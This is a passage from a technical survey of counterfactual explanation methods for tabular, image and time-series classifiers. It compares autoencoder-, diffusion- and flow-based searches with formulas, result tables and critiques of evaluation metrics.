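ρ(i, j) = Σ P(xᵢ, xⱼ) · log( P(xᵢ, xⱼ) / (P(xᵢ) P(xⱼ)) )

ρ is zero if the features are independent and, unlike a correlation, can detect curved relationships. The loss is the average absolute difference between ρ in the original rows and ρ in the counterfactuals. Other terms reward the target class and small changes. The user supplies a mask of fixed features with each input, and the method copies their original values into the result, so the fixed features can differ between applicants without retraining.

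The table compares RealAC with C-CHVAE and DiCE, which searches the original features. The dependency score measures how well the counterfactuals preserve relationships between features, and higher scores are better.

| Dataset | Valid: RealAC | Valid: C-CHVAE | Valid: DiCE | Dependency: RealAC | Dependency: C-CHVAE | Dependency: DiCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, curved relationships | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.51 |
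| Diabetes | 99% | 82% | 95% | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.47 |
| Sangiovese (synthetic vineyard data) | 100% | 97% | 100% | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.43 |
| Adult | 98% | 92% | 99% | 0.84 | 0.77 | 0.56 |

On a fifth dataset, the published results for C-CHVAE and DiCE are almost identical on every measure, probably because of a copying error. RealAC does only slightly better than C-CHVAE on dependency, except on Adult, even though only RealAC trains for this property, so an ordinary VAE seems to preserve much of the structure without such training. On Adult, RealAC made larger changes than DiCE, with an average distance of 1.61 compared with 0.72, partly because it changed categories more often.

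Mutual information measures the strength of a relationship but not its direction. If insulin rose with glucose in the data but fell as glucose rose in the counterfactuals, ρ could be the same. Mutual information also describes a group of rows, so a single row can still break a rule. Arefeen and colleagues give the example of two features that must add up to a constant, a rule their loss does not enforce. They also acknowledge that RealAC does not aim for sparsity.

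### Whether an autoencoder helps with few columns

*CEL* compared seven methods for explaining individual predictions and found that none was best on every measure. C-CHVAE, the only one that searches a VAE's latent space, had near-perfect validity and high plausibility. It was also the fastest, averaging 11.7 seconds, while the prototype method took 474. PPCEF, which searches the original features and uses a normalizing flow to keep the result plausible, matched C-CHVAE's validity and plausibility with smaller changes. However, *CEL* also measures plausibility with a flow, which may favour PPCEF. DiCE changed the fewest features.

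*CEL* does not relate its results to the number of columns. Zhang and colleagues' five datasets offer a more direct test, because four of them have 7 to 11 columns. The table gives the average squared change in numerical features and Van Looveren and Klaise's ratio of reconstruction errors. Lower is better for both.

| Dataset (columns) | Change: feature descent | Change: C-CHVAE | Change: REVISE | Change: Gaussian process | Ratio: feature descent | Ratio: C-CHVAE | Ratio: REVISE | Ratio: Gaussian process |
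|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lending Club (7) | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.36 | 1.35 | 0.57 | 0.89 | 0.85 |
| Give Me Some Credit (10) | 0.04 | 0.21 | 0.23 | 0.03 | 1.04 | 1.14 | 1.18 | 1.05 |
| Law school (11) | 0.17 | 0.99 | 0.71 | 0.37 | 1.73 | 0.95 | 1.56 | 1.01 |
| Adult (11) | 0.28 | 0.80 | 0.98 | 0.28 | 1.29 | 2.43 | 1.08 | 0.98 |
| FICO (39) | 0.09 | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.11 | 1.11 | 1.14 | 1.13 | 1.09 |

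C-CHVAE and REVISE always made larger changes than feature descent, but improved the ratio in only five of ten comparisons. They usually had higher validity rates, at 72% to 99% against 57% to 81% for feature descent. Some of their good ratios may also be misleading, because a method that gives everyone nearly the same typical row can score well for plausibility while explaining little about each person. On Lending Club, C-CHVAE's counterfactuals for different people were on average 0.23 apart, compared with 0.76 for feature descent, and REVISE's were slightly closer together than C-CHVAE's.

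The Gaussian-process method produced valid counterfactuals 99% of the time on all five datasets and usually made much smaller changes than the latent searches. The comparison favours it somewhat, because Zhang and colleagues tuned β for their own method and ran the others with default settings, but the findings agree with PPCEF's results in *CEL*. For tables with around ten columns, a model of the data seems more useful for judging candidate rows than for generating them, since a search over the original columns can leave most columns unchanged.

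## Images: realism and unwanted changes

A search can edit a table's columns directly, without a decoder. Editing a photograph's pixels directly tends to produce adversarial noise, so much of the work on image counterfactuals has gone into improving decoders. Recent decoders draw convincing faces, which early ones did not, but they can also change parts of the image unrelated to the decision.

### DiVE and the limits of VAE decoders

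A counterfactual for a smile classifier usually adds or removes a smile. Rodríguez, Caccia and colleagues (2021), in *Beyond Trivial Counterfactual Explanations with Diverse Valuable Explanations*, call this trivial, because it doesn't help a developer find out whether the classifier also relies on something else, such as hair colour. Their method, DiVE, looks for several different changes at once. It uses a disentangled VAE, whose training encourages each number in the code to control a separate attribute, and optimises n changes δ₁, …, δₙ to the starting code together. The loss is

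Σᵢ [ ℓ(f(D(z0 + δᵢ)), y') + λ · (‖x − D(z0 + δᵢ)‖₁ + γ‖δᵢ‖₁) ] + α · √( Σᵢ≠ⱼ cos²(δᵢ, δⱼ) )

The last term rewards diversity. It is zero when the changes are all perpendicular to one another and grows as they line up.

Even perpendicular changes can all alter the smile, because several numbers in the code may describe it. The fullest version of DiVE therefore measures how strongly each number affects the prediction, groups the numbers that act together, and confines each change to one group. For a classifier that predicted whether a face was young, 51% of this version's explanations were non-trivial, compared with 44% without the groups and 5% for an earlier GAN-based method.

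DiVE's decoder was its weak point. Rodríguez and colleagues trained it to produce images that matched the originals in the features of a pretrained network instead of in pixels, which improved the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) on a smile task from 55.9 to 29.4. Even so, DiVE did badly on CelebA-HQ, a set of sharper face photographs, probably because its images were blurry. In the results that Guo, Christensen and colleagues (2026) collected for *MaskDiME*, DiVE's FID was 107.0, and a face-recognition network matched only 35.7% of its counterfactuals to the original person.

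Vercheval and Pižurica (2021) explain in *Hierarchical Variational Autoencoders for Visual Counterfactuals* that a VAE must balance reconstruction quality against its ability to generate new images, especially detailed ones. Their VAE encodes a face in layers, from coarse to fine. Its reconstructions had an FID of 48.1 before any edit, compared with 66.0 for the counterfactuals (lower is better). When the fine layers kept their full influence, changing the class in the latent code changed the classifier's decision for only 13.9% of faces. Removing that influence raised the rate to 100%, but the faces lost detail.

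GAN generators, like the one in Perceptual Counterfactual Geodesics, draw sharper images, and diffusion models have since largely replaced both.

### Measures of realism and unwanted change

To calculate FID, a standard image network turns each set of images into features. If there were only one feature, with mean m and standard deviation s, the distance between the two sets would be

(m₁ − m₂)² + (s₁ − s₂)²

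The full version does the same for all the features and their correlations. It is a poor test when the real images are the inputs themselves, because a method that returned every photograph unchanged would get a perfect score of zero. *Adversarial Counterfactual Visual Explanations* (2023), which introduced a method called ACE, reduces this bias with a split version, sFID, which divides the photographs into two random halves, compares counterfactuals made from one half with the photographs in the other, and averages ten repetitions. Unchanged photographs would not score zero on sFID, since the two halves differ.

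Studies of faces usually add several measures of unwanted change.

| Measure | Meaning | Better |
|---|---|---|
| Face verification | Share of counterfactuals that a face-recognition network matches to the original person | Higher |
| Attributes changed (MNAC) | Average number of facial attributes that differ, such as glasses or hair colour | Lower |
| Correlation difference (CD) | How far the changes in other attributes depart from their usual correlation with the target attribute | Lower |
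| COUT | How far the classifier's output moves towards the target class, taking into account how sparse the changes are | Higher |

### Latent diffusion

A diffusion model generates images by removing noise in small steps. During training, a network learns to predict the Gaussian noise mixed into a photograph. To edit an existing photograph, the model adds only some noise, so that the photograph keeps its main structure, and then removes it, guided by the classifier's gradient.

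Latent diffusion does this to an autoencoder's codes, which are much smaller than images. Farid, Schrodi and colleagues (2023), in *Latent Diffusion Counterfactual Explanations*, use it in a method called LDCE. The starting point is a noisy code,

z = √a · z0 + √(1 − a) · ε

where ε is the noise and a is the share of the original code's variance that remains. The classifier cannot judge a noisy code, so at each step the method takes the predicted noise ε̂ and estimates the clean code:

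ẑ = (z − √(1 − a) · ε̂) / √a

The method decodes ẑ, classifies the image, and uses the chain rule to carry the gradient back through the decoder to z. The decoder is frozen, so its weights stay fixed while the code changes.

The diffusion model is essential here, because when Farid and colleagues ran a gradient search on the autoencoder's codes without one, it produced only imperceptible, adversarial changes. Latent-CF, however, made less scattered edits to MNIST digits with just a plain autoencoder. An autoencoder for photographs has to reproduce almost any texture, so its decoder can probably reproduce adversarial patterns too.

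LDCE also filters the classifier's gradient. For each small patch of the code, it compares the gradient with the direction in which the diffusion model would move the code to make the image look more like the target class. If the angle between them is too large, it sets the gradient to zero in that patch. On ImageNet, the filter improved FID from 21.7 to 14.0 but lowered the flip rate from 98% to 83%.

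The counterfactuals revealed some classifier weaknesses. ResNet-50, a widely used classifier, had mislabelled a photograph of a young bald eagle. The counterfactual that corrected the label gave the bird a white head, which young bald eagles do not yet have. Farid and colleagues then found 50 more photographs of young bald eagles, and ResNet-50 mislabelled 88% of them.

### CLEAR step by step

In their method CLEAR, Zeng and colleagues replace diffusion with flow matching, which learns a direction of travel from noise to data. Training mixes a code with noise along a straight line,

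z(t) = t · z0 + (1 − t) · ε

where t = 0 is pure noise and t = 1 is the clean code. A network learns to predict the velocity z0 − ε from z(t) and t. Many pairs of codes and noise could have produced the same mixture, so it learns their average velocity. Generation then repeats z ← z + Δt · v, where v is the predicted velocity.

Zeng and colleagues attribute the weakness of earlier latent methods to errors in the VAE decoder and to a conflict between the generator and the classifier. The generator moves the code towards a natural image, while the classifier's gradient may move it the opposite way. Flow matching gives the generator's direction explicitly as v, so CLEAR can measure the conflict.

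1. Encode the photograph and mix 60% of its code with 40% noise. Mark an initial editable region, the mask M, using a heat map of the areas that matter most for the target class.
2. Predict the velocity v, estimate the clean code as z + (1 − t) · v, and decode it. Put the original pixels back outside the mask.
3. Classify this image and compute u, the direction in z that most reduces the classification loss.
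4. If u points partly against v, split it into a part parallel to v and a part perpendicular to it. Keep the perpendicular part and multiply the parallel part by 1 − β, where β = −cos(u, v) / 0.5, up to a maximum of 1.
5. Scale the result so that it is no longer than v, and add it to v.
6. Update the mask with a new heat map. Keep the highest-scoring pixels, discard all but the largest connected region, and widen it slightly.
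7. Take a step of Δt = 0.02, using the adjusted velocity inside the mask and the plain v outside it. Return to line 2 until t = 1, which takes 20 steps.
8. Decode the final code z' and paste the original pixels back outside the final mask: x' = M · D(z') + (1 − M) · x.

For example, let v = (1, 0) and u = (−0.7, 2.4). The cosine of the angle between them is −0.28, so β = 0.56 and the part of u that opposes v shrinks from −0.7 to −0.31. After scaling, the adjusted velocity is about (0.87, 0.99). The code still moves towards a natural image, but also towards the target class.

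Across five tasks, CLEAR kept between 83% and 89% of the conflicting part, so it usually weakens the conflict without removing it. Conflict became more frequent but generally weaker towards the end of generation.

### Results on faces and ImageNet

Zeng and colleagues tested CLEAR on 256 by 256 pixel photographs. On CelebA-HQ, the tasks were to change a classifier's prediction of whether a person was smiling or whether they were young. On ImageNet, the tasks were to turn sorrel horses into zebras, Persian cats into Egyptian cats, cougars into cheetahs, and the reverse. All the networks were already trained, and the only setting that varied between tasks was the mask size.

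The table shows the results for smiles. DiVE, LDCE, ECED and CLEAR search a latent space, while MaskDiME and RCSB edit images directly. MaskDiME, by Guo and colleagues, is a diffusion method that updates its masks at every step. RCSB, from *Rethinking Visual Counterfactual Explanations Through Region Constraint* (2024), confines its edits to a fixed region.

| Method | FID | sFID | Attributes changed | Correlation difference | COUT | Flip rate |
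|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiVE | 107.0 | – | 7.41 | – | – | – |
| LDCE | 13.6 | 25.8 | 2.44 | 1.68 | 0.34 | – |
| ECED | 7.56 | 24.9 | 1.32 | 5.08 | 0.84 | – |
| CLEAR | 2.18 | 17.4 | 1.30 | 2.28 | 0.65 | 99.6% |
| MaskDiME | 2.51 | 18.1 | 1.41 | 2.67 | 0.69 | 99.4% |
| RCSB | 3.04 | 20.0 | 1.22 | 3.22 | 0.83 | 98.9% |

CLEAR had the best FID and sFID and ran 2.5 times as fast as MaskDiME, but RCSB changed fewer attributes, LDCE had a better correlation difference, and three methods had a better COUT. On the age task, CLEAR again had the best FID (4.11, compared with 4.43 for MaskDiME), but ECED changed fewer attributes (0.84 on average, compared with 1.38 for CLEAR).

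The comparison with the other latent methods is uneven. ECED's results come from a different classifier and 512 by 512 pixel images. LDCE used a general-purpose diffusion model, whereas CLEAR used a flow trained on CelebA-HQ faces. Results on the smile task may also not carry over to other tasks. *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers* (2025) found that ACE did best on smiles but was less reliable on other datasets.

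On ImageNet, RCSB produced more realistic images than CLEAR for all three pairs, as measured by FID.

| Method | Sorrel and zebra | Persian and Egyptian cat | Cougar and cheetah |
|---|---|---|---|
| LDCE | 84.2 | 102.7 | 71.0 |
| ECED | 63.1 | 44.3 | 47.0 |
| CLEAR | 24.3 | 26.7 | 21.6 |
| MaskDiME | 32.5 | 36.2 | 37.4 |
| RCSB | 8.0 | 23.0 | 17.2 |

CLEAR changed the prediction for at least 99.9% of these images, compared with 94.7% for RCSB on horses and zebras.

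### Pasted pixels and the estimated mask

Zeng and colleagues also removed parts of CLEAR one at a time on the smile task.

| Version | FID | Attributes changed | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 2.18 | 1.30 | 99.6% |
| Keep all of the conflicting part | 4.47 | 2.16 | 99.7% |
| Remove all of the conflicting part | 3.66 | 1.63 | 95.6% |
| Keep the first mask throughout | 3.40 | 1.57 | 93.7% |
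| Do not paste pixels at the end | 3.52 | 1.61 | 99.6% |

Without the final pasting, CLEAR's FID would be worse than those of MaskDiME and RCSB, so its lead on this measure depends on the pasted pixels. For smiles, the mask starts from the top 5% of pixels (about 3,300 of 65,536), so most of each counterfactual is copied from the input. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that large unmodified regions like these can bias FID. The same bias may have helped MaskDiME, whose FID on another set of faces fell from 15.94 without masks to 0.71 with them, although the masks also removed visible artefacts. CLEAR's lead on sFID is better evidence, but Zeng and colleagues did not report sFID without the pasting.

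Pasting reduces the mean squared difference from the original outside the mask from 0.011 to zero. Zeng and colleagues point out that this difference is zero by construction. It would be zero for any mask, including one in the wrong place. Inside the mask, the reported change still includes reconstruction error.

The mask is an estimate based on a heat map of the classifier's attention, and CLEAR keeps only the largest connected region. If a classifier recognised smiles from both the mouth and the corners of the eyes, the mask might cover only the mouth. The user would then see unchanged eyes and could wrongly conclude that they played no part in the decision. A mask that is too small can also make the search fail. Starting from the top 3% of pixels instead of 5% lowered the flip rate to 88%. Zeng and colleagues note that their tests do not establish whether the mask is accurate or whether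 the image looks continuous at the mask's edge.

Luu, Le and colleagues (2025), in *From Visual Explanations to Counterfactual Explanations with Latent Diffusion*, protect the background differently in ECED. They use a heat map for the original class to mark the region to edit. For each photograph, they then spend 500 steps adjusting both the code of the background and the decoder's weights to minimise

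‖(1 − M) · (x − D(z))‖

The search that follows sets the classifier's gradient to zero outside the mask. Because one decoder generates the whole image, this should leave a less abrupt edge than pasting does. It reduces the background error but does not eliminate it. On 100 images, the mean squared difference was 0.0050 after tuning and 0.0081 in the final counterfactuals. Each explanation took about 150 seconds. ECED depends on an estimated mask too, and the user has to set its threshold. A stricter threshold, which left a smaller area to edit, lowered the flip rate from 100% to 95%.

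### PLACE and the density of codes

Masks limit where an edit can happen, but the new content also has to look right. Lenkiewicz, Musiałek and colleagues (2026), in *Plausible Visual Counterfactual Explanations in Latent Space with Normalizing Flows*, address this with a density term. Their method, PLACE, uses an ordinary autoencoder and trains a normalizing flow on its codes. Unlike the flow in CLEAR, which supplies a direction, this one calculates p(z | y'), the probability density of a code within the target class. The search minimises

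λ₁ · max(0.55 − f(D(z)), 0) + λ₂ · ‖z − z0‖₂ − λ₃ · log p(z | y') + λ₄ · LPIPS(x, D(z))

where f is the probability of the target class. On faces, the first term stops pushing once this probability reaches 0.55. LPIPS measures the difference between two images using the features of a pretrained network.

On a smile task with CelebA faces, all three methods in the table changed every prediction.

| Method | LPIPS (lower is better) | FID (lower is better) | Log density (higher is better) |
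|---|---|---|---|
| PLACE | 0.21 | 124 | −1,951 |
| Clarity | 0.24 | 105 | −2,210 |
| REVISE | 0.95 | 443 | −1,909 |

REVISE produced by far the worst images but had the highest density, even though only PLACE optimises density. A code can evidently have a high density for its class under the flow and still decode into a poor image. On MNIST, PLACE did have the highest density (−121, compared with −134 for Clarity and −136 for REVISE), but its codes moved slightly further from their starting points. Lenkiewicz and colleagues left a comparison with diffusion methods to future work.

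### Diffusion autoencoders for foundation models

Bender and Morik (2026) avoid the search in *Visual Disentangled Diffusion Autoencoders*. Their encoder is a foundation model, a large pretrained network such as CLIP, and they train only a diffusion decoder to turn its codes back into images. A second code preserves details such as the background, as in the method of Bender, Kunz and colleagues.

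Edits follow a fixed list of directions in the code. If labels for attributes are available, Bender and Morik rotate the codes so that the directions line up with those attributes. Otherwise they use the directions in which the codes vary most. They approximate the classifier with a linear score w · z and, for each direction v, calculate the counterfactual code in one step:

z' = z0 − 2 · (w · z0) / (w · v) · v

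This reverses the sign of the score. If w · z0 = 3 and w · v = 1, the code moves by −6v and the new score is −3. If w · v is only 0.1, the code has to move by −60v, which may take it well outside the range the decoder can handle. Bender and Morik suspect that some of their edits fail for this reason.

They measured success with a non-adversarial flip rate, which counts a counterfactual only if it also changes the prediction of a second classifier, trained from scratch to imitate the first. Noise that exploits one network's particular weights is unlikely to change both predictions. The table shows the results for two blond-hair classifiers, a ResNet-18 and one built on CLIP. SCE is the method from *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers*, and DiDAE is Bender and Morik's.

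| Method | Non-adversarial flips: ResNet-18 | Non-adversarial flips: CLIP | Images per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiME | 20.0% | 10.5% | 0.01 |
| ACE | 26.5% | 11.5% | 0.01 |
| FastDiME | 12.0% | 11.5% | 1.25 |
| SCE | 92.0% | – | 0.02 |
| DiDAE | 42.0% | 49.0% | 12.04 |

DiDAE was about 600 times as fast as SCE, but more than half of its counterfactuals failed the test. Bender and Morik attribute part of the gap to the second code, which they obtain by running diffusion backwards on the original image. This process loses information and can smooth away detail. Zeng and colleagues did not use this test, so CLEAR's flip rate of 99.6% may include some adversarial changes.

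The speed is useful for correcting classifiers, which requires many counterfactuals. In the hair task, 98% of the training images followed a false link between hair colour and gender. When a counterfactual changed the classifier's prediction but not the hair, Bender and Morik added it to the training data with the original image's label. Retraining raised the ResNet-18's accuracy, averaged over the four combinations of hair colour and gender, from 74.3% to 78.3%. The best of four other correction methods reached 77.5%.

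## Time series: shape over time and local edits

Each heartbeat in ECG200 is a series of 96 voltage readings. Their order matters because neighbouring readings together form a spike or a wave. Suppose one beat has a spike with readings (0.2, 1, 2, 1, 0.2), and a classifier labels a beat abnormal if any reading is above 1. The table compares two ways to change this prediction. L1 is the sum of the absolute changes, L2 is the Euclidean distance, and L∞ is the largest single change.

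| Change | Result | L1 | L2 | L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower only the peak | (0.2, 1, 1, 1, 0.2) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Halve the whole spike | (0.1, 0.5, 1, 0.5, 0.1) | 2.2 | 1.23 | 1 |

Halving all five readings keeps the spike's shape. Lowering only the peak is a smaller change by L1 and L2, but it leaves the spike with a flat top, which looks more like a recording fault than a normal beat.

Timing causes a similar problem. Moving the spike in (0, 0, 4, 0, 0, 0) one step later gives an L2 distance of 5.66, while deleting it gives a distance of 4. Minimising L2 therefore favours removing a spike over shifting it slightly. Dynamic time warping instead stretches and compresses the time axis to line up similar shapes before comparing them, so it gives a distance of zero between the original and the shifted series.

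### What the autoencoder preserves

A convolutional encoder slides small filters along the series, so each number in its code describes a short stretch at a known position. A recurrent encoder, usually a long short-term memory network (LSTM), takes the readings one at a time and updates a running summary, so it can in principle relate the end of a heartbeat to its start. But a recurrent decoder can carry a change at one step into every later step.

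LatentCF++ adapts Latent-CF to time series. In its convolutional autoencoder, changing one number in the code affects only a short stretch of the series. The encoder halves the length of the series twice and stores 32 numbers at each remaining position. The decoder has three layers, each of which mixes only neighbouring positions, and it doubles the length after each of the first two. A change at one position of the code spreads to 3 positions after the first layer, 6 after the first doubling, 8 after the second layer, 16 after the second doubling and 18 after the last layer, so it can alter at most 18 readings.

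This code is longer than the input, however. A heartbeat with 96 readings becomes 24 positions with 32 numbers each, or 768 numbers. A code this large can store small irregularities as well as the overall shape, so the decoder may be able to produce adversarial changes that a smaller code would rule out.

Other autoencoders compress the whole series into one short vector. The numbers in that vector do not correspond to particular times, so changing one of them can alter every reading.

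### LatentCF++

Wang, Samsten and two colleagues developed LatentCF++ in 2021, after they repeated the Latent-CF experiments and found that the search often failed to produce valid counterfactuals. They blamed plain gradient descent, which can get stuck unless the user finds a suitable step size, and replaced it with Adam, a widely used optimiser. Adam keeps a running average m of the gradient and a running average v of its square. Apart from a correction in the early steps, it updates each number in the code by

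z ← z − η · m / √v

Dividing by √v largely cancels the size of the gradient. The first step moves each coordinate by η whether its gradient is 0.01 or 10, so the search keeps moving on plateaus where plain gradient descent nearly stops. Unlike Latent-CF, LatentCF++ also checks that the probability of the desired class has crossed the decision threshold.

The researchers tested LatentCF++ on 40 two-class UCR datasets, with series of 24 to 2,709 readings. With convolutional networks, 99.2% of its counterfactuals were valid on average, compared with less than 20% for both Latent-CF and gradient descent on the readings. The counterfactuals from LatentCF++ were also close to the decision boundary, with an average probability only 0.017 above the threshold.

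The comparison does not show how much of the improvement came from Adam. Some of Latent-CF's failures may have been near misses that the threshold check alone would have fixed. The step sizes may also have put Latent-CF at a disadvantage. The researchers tried η between 0.0001 and 0.001, which suits Adam because its steps are roughly η long. Plain gradient descent multiplies η by the gradient, so the earlier worked search on two features would take more than ten thousand steps at η = 0.001.

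The strongest competitor was a method for random shapelet forests, which are collections of decision trees that test for short patterns called shapelets. On the 20 datasets with more than 500 series, its counterfactuals were always valid and had an average L2 distance of 0.29 from the input, compared with 0.39 for LatentCF++. But it works only with random shapelet forests, whereas LatentCF++ works with any differentiable classifier.

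Recurrent networks did worse than convolutional ones. The LSTM version of LatentCF++ had an average distance of 2.54 on the same 20 datasets, and its autoencoder had the highest reconstruction loss on most of them. In a published ECG example, its counterfactual differed from the original beat at many time steps, while the convolutional version's stayed close to it. The researchers found that distance depended strongly on how well the autoencoder reconstructed the series. They also had trouble training the networks on datasets with fewer than 500 series.

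### Glacier and the choice of time steps

LatentCF++ has no way to keep part of a series unchanged. Wang, Samsten and colleagues (2024), in *Glacier*, added a penalty that makes some time steps more expensive to change than others. The search minimises

w · (prediction loss) + (1 − w) · (weighted distance between x and D(z))

where w was 0.5 in the main experiments. The distance gives each reading its own weight, and a reading with a weight of zero can change at no cost. Glacier can also search the readings directly, with x' in place of D(z).

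| Version | Readings that the penalty leaves free to change |
|---|---|
| Unconstrained | All |
| Uniform | None |
| Example-specific | Segments chosen for each input |
| Global | Intervals chosen once for the whole dataset |

A third-party implementation, tscf-eval's *Source code for tscf_eval.counterfactuals.glacier*, has an example-specific version that works on the readings without an autoencoder. It chooses the free segments as follows.

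1. Cut the series into up to 11 segments at points where its pattern changes.
2. Make 100 variants of the series. In each, replace about half the segments, chosen at random, with a smooth background signal.
3. Classify the variants and fit a linear model that estimates how much each segment supports the original class.
4. Give a weight of 0 to the quarter of the segments that support it least, and a weight of 1 to the rest.

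This choice affects what the user learns. If the classifier labels a heartbeat abnormal because of a tall spike, the segment containing the spike supports the original class most and so receives a weight of 1. The penalty then discourages the search from lowering the spike, and the counterfactual may change a different part of the beat instead.

The weights offer less protection with an autoencoder. In the earlier example with readings (1, 3, 6, 8), the decoder always gives the first two readings the same value, so it cannot return 1 and 3, however heavily the user weights them. The penalty can discourage further changes to protected readings, but it cannot restore detail that the code lacks.

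Glacier also needs a usable gradient, although its paper calls it model-agnostic. tscf-eval estimates the gradient from the classifier's probabilities, but warns that this may work badly with tree-based classifiers.

Wang and colleagues tested Glacier on the same number of UCR datasets as LatentCF++. They found that it stayed closer to the input and changed fewer readings than three competitors, with validity comparable to the best of them. *Multi-SpaCE* (2025) could not reproduce such high validity when it ran Glacier with the recommended settings on up to 100 test series from each of eight two-class datasets. It tested Glacier searching either the readings or an autoencoder's codes. The distances below are average L2 distances over the valid counterfactuals only.

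| Dataset | Training series | Valid: readings | Valid: codes | Distance: readings | Distance: codes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee | 28 | 75% | 46% | 0.37 | 12.32 |
| GunPoint | 50 | 38% | 30% | 0.43 | 4.02 |
| ItalyPowerDemand | 67 | 6% | 13% | 0.39 | 1.28 |
| ECG200 | 100 | 17% | 13% | 0.42 | 1.97 |
| ProximalPhalanxOutlineCorrect | 600 | 99% | 57% | 0.07 | 0.25 |
| Strawberry | 613 | 88% | 62% | 0.11 | 0.22 |
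| HandOutlines | 1,000 | 100% | 99% | 0.14 | 0.31 |
| FordA | 3,601 | 20% | 38% | 0.59 | 5.60 |

Searching the codes lowered validity on six of the eight datasets and increased the distance on all of them. The increase was greatest on Coffee, which has only 28 training series, far too few for an autoencoder to learn from. FordA has plenty of training data, but its classes differ in the frequencies their series contain. An autoencoder that smooths the series would lose some of this frequency information, which may explain the large distance there.

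The penalty is one likely reason for the low validity rates, because it can stop the search before it reaches the boundary, as the distance term in REVISE can. The classifiers also differed, since Wang and colleagues used a network that combines LSTM and convolutional layers, while *Multi-SpaCE* used InceptionTime, a convolutional network. *MASCOTS* (2025) nevertheless ran Glacier with a convolutional autoencoder because that combination had the highest validity in earlier results. Anyone who uses Glacier as a baseline should therefore report its settings and check its validity on their own classifier.

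Searching the codes gave more plausible results than searching the readings on one measure but not on another. On GunPoint, searching the codes gave a better outlier score from an autoencoder (0.58 against 0.76, where lower is better). Searching the readings gave a better score from an isolation forest (0.16 against 0.35), which scores a series by how easily random splits separate it from the others. The two measures also gave conflicting results on Coffee. The autoencoder's score may be biased towards series that another autoencoder has smoothed.

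### LASTS and rules about subsequences

A single counterfactual shows a series that the classifier labels differently, but the user must still work out which part of its shape matters. LASTS (Guidotti et al., 2020; extended by Spinnato et al., 2023) adds rules about subsequences, such as "if the series contains this dip, the classifier labels it abnormal". It needs only the classifier's predictions.

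1. Encode the series, sample many codes near z0, decode them and classify the results.
2. Fit a decision tree that predicts these classes from the codes. The tree imitates the classifier near the input.
3. Use the tree to select codes on each side of the boundary. Decode some with the original class as examples and some with a different class as counterexamples.
4. Describe each decoded series by the subsequences it contains, and fit another decision tree to these descriptions.
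5. Turn the path that the input follows through this tree into a rule for its class. Turn a nearby path to another class into a counterfactual rule.

The tree on the codes could produce rules such as "the third number is above 0.4", but users could not interpret them. The tree on the subsequences instead tests for shapes that a person can see in a plot.

A method can test whether a series contains a subsequence by sliding the subsequence along the series and measuring its distance from the closest match. Suppose the subsequence is (0, 2, 0) and a match must be within a distance of 0.5. The series (0, 0, 2, 0, 1) contains it exactly. If the autoencoder flattens the peak to 1.2, the distance becomes 0.8 and the series no longer matches. A decoder that weakens every spike could therefore remove the pattern that the rules depend on most.

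The user can check a rule on the original series x, because a subsequence test does not require the decoder. If the rule describes the decoded series well but does not apply to x, reconstruction has probably changed something important. A rule that is correct about the tree can still be wrong about the classifier if the tree imitates the classifier poorly, so the user also needs to know how often the two agree on the sampled series.

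LASTS must sample codes from both sides of the boundary, since a tree fitted to a single class has nothing to separate. If the input is far from the boundary, a small neighbourhood around z0 may contain no counterexamples. The version by Spinnato and colleagues therefore first uses growing spheres to search outwards from z0 for a code with a different class. It also produces a heat map of the most important parts of the series.

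### A learned policy and the spread of changes

Across 13 UCR datasets, the learned policy of Li and colleagues had mean and median flip rates of 0.95, and its rates on individual datasets were mostly between 0.8 and 1. TimeX and Info-CELS, which edit the readings, often had flip rates close to 1 but fell below 0.7 on some datasets. The latent version of Glacier did well on some datasets and produced no valid counterfactuals on others.

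The policy's counterfactuals had larger L1 and L2 distances than those of methods that edit readings directly. Li and colleagues attribute this to the decoder, which spreads a change in the code over many time steps. A GunPoint series, which records a person's hand movements, has 150 readings, so changing every reading by 0.1 gives an L1 distance of 15, an L2 distance of 1.22 and an L∞ distance of 0.1. Changing one reading by 1 gives a distance of 1 on all three measures. The policy was competitive on L∞, so its changes affected many readings but were rarely large at any one of them.

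Training already penalises the L1 and squared L2 distances between the input and the decoded result. Some of the remaining distance is probably reconstruction error, which this penalty cannot fully remove.

Li and colleagues measured plausibility with three outlier detectors trained on the original training data. Lower scores are better. The policy averaged about 0.15 with an isolation forest and close to zero with the other two detectors. With a one-class support vector machine, which draws a boundary around the training data, the policy scored below 0.1 on every dataset, while Glacier's scores ranged from 0 to 1.

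These scores have two weaknesses. The detectors were trained on all classes together, so a counterfactual can score well while still resembling its original class. Some datasets also provide little data for learning what a normal series looks like, with only 20 training series in Chinatown and 23 in TwoLeadECG. The autoencoders were trained on the same few series, with codes of 8, 16, 32 or 64 numbers. Li and colleagues chose the code size with the lowest reconstruction error. Chinatown's series have only 24 readings, so the two largest codes would be longer than the input.

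Li and colleagues also trained the policy without its memory of past attempts. The flip rates varied more, from 0.5 to 0.99, although the median rose slightly. Distances hardly changed, but the valid counterfactuals had clearly worse outlier scores, so a policy can evidently learn to change the class without learning to produce realistic series.

Plots of the GunPoint counterfactuals partly support the scores. In this dataset, the hand rises and then falls. The policy mostly preserved that movement, while Glacier, TimeX and Wachter and colleagues' method tended to add abrupt jumps or distort the peak. The policy's series still had small irregularities, which Li and colleagues attribute partly to the autoencoder.

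### Editing separate segments with CELT

Glacier discourages changes outside selected time steps, but its latent space is not structured to keep changes local. *Counterfactual Explanations via Latent Structure for Time Series Classification* (Yamaguchi, Kaji and colleagues, 2026) describes CELT, a method whose latent space lets the search edit one segment of time without editing the rest. During training, CELT also clusters the codes of series in the desired class and pushes other codes away from these clusters. To explain a prediction, it uses the clusters to guide a search for the smallest number of segments whose edits produce the desired class.

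A 96-reading heartbeat could be divided into eight segments of 12 readings, each with its own code. If moving two of these codes towards a cluster of normal beats changes the prediction, the explanation involves 24 of the 96 readings. With a single code for the whole beat, the search could not choose which segments to change.

CELT also works with classifiers that have no gradient and with one-class models, which learn what normal data look like and flag everything else. One-class models are common where faults are rare, for example when a factory has thousands of recordings of a healthy machine and almost none of a broken one. The desired class is then "normal", and the explanation shows which parts of a recording would have to change for the model to classify it as normal.

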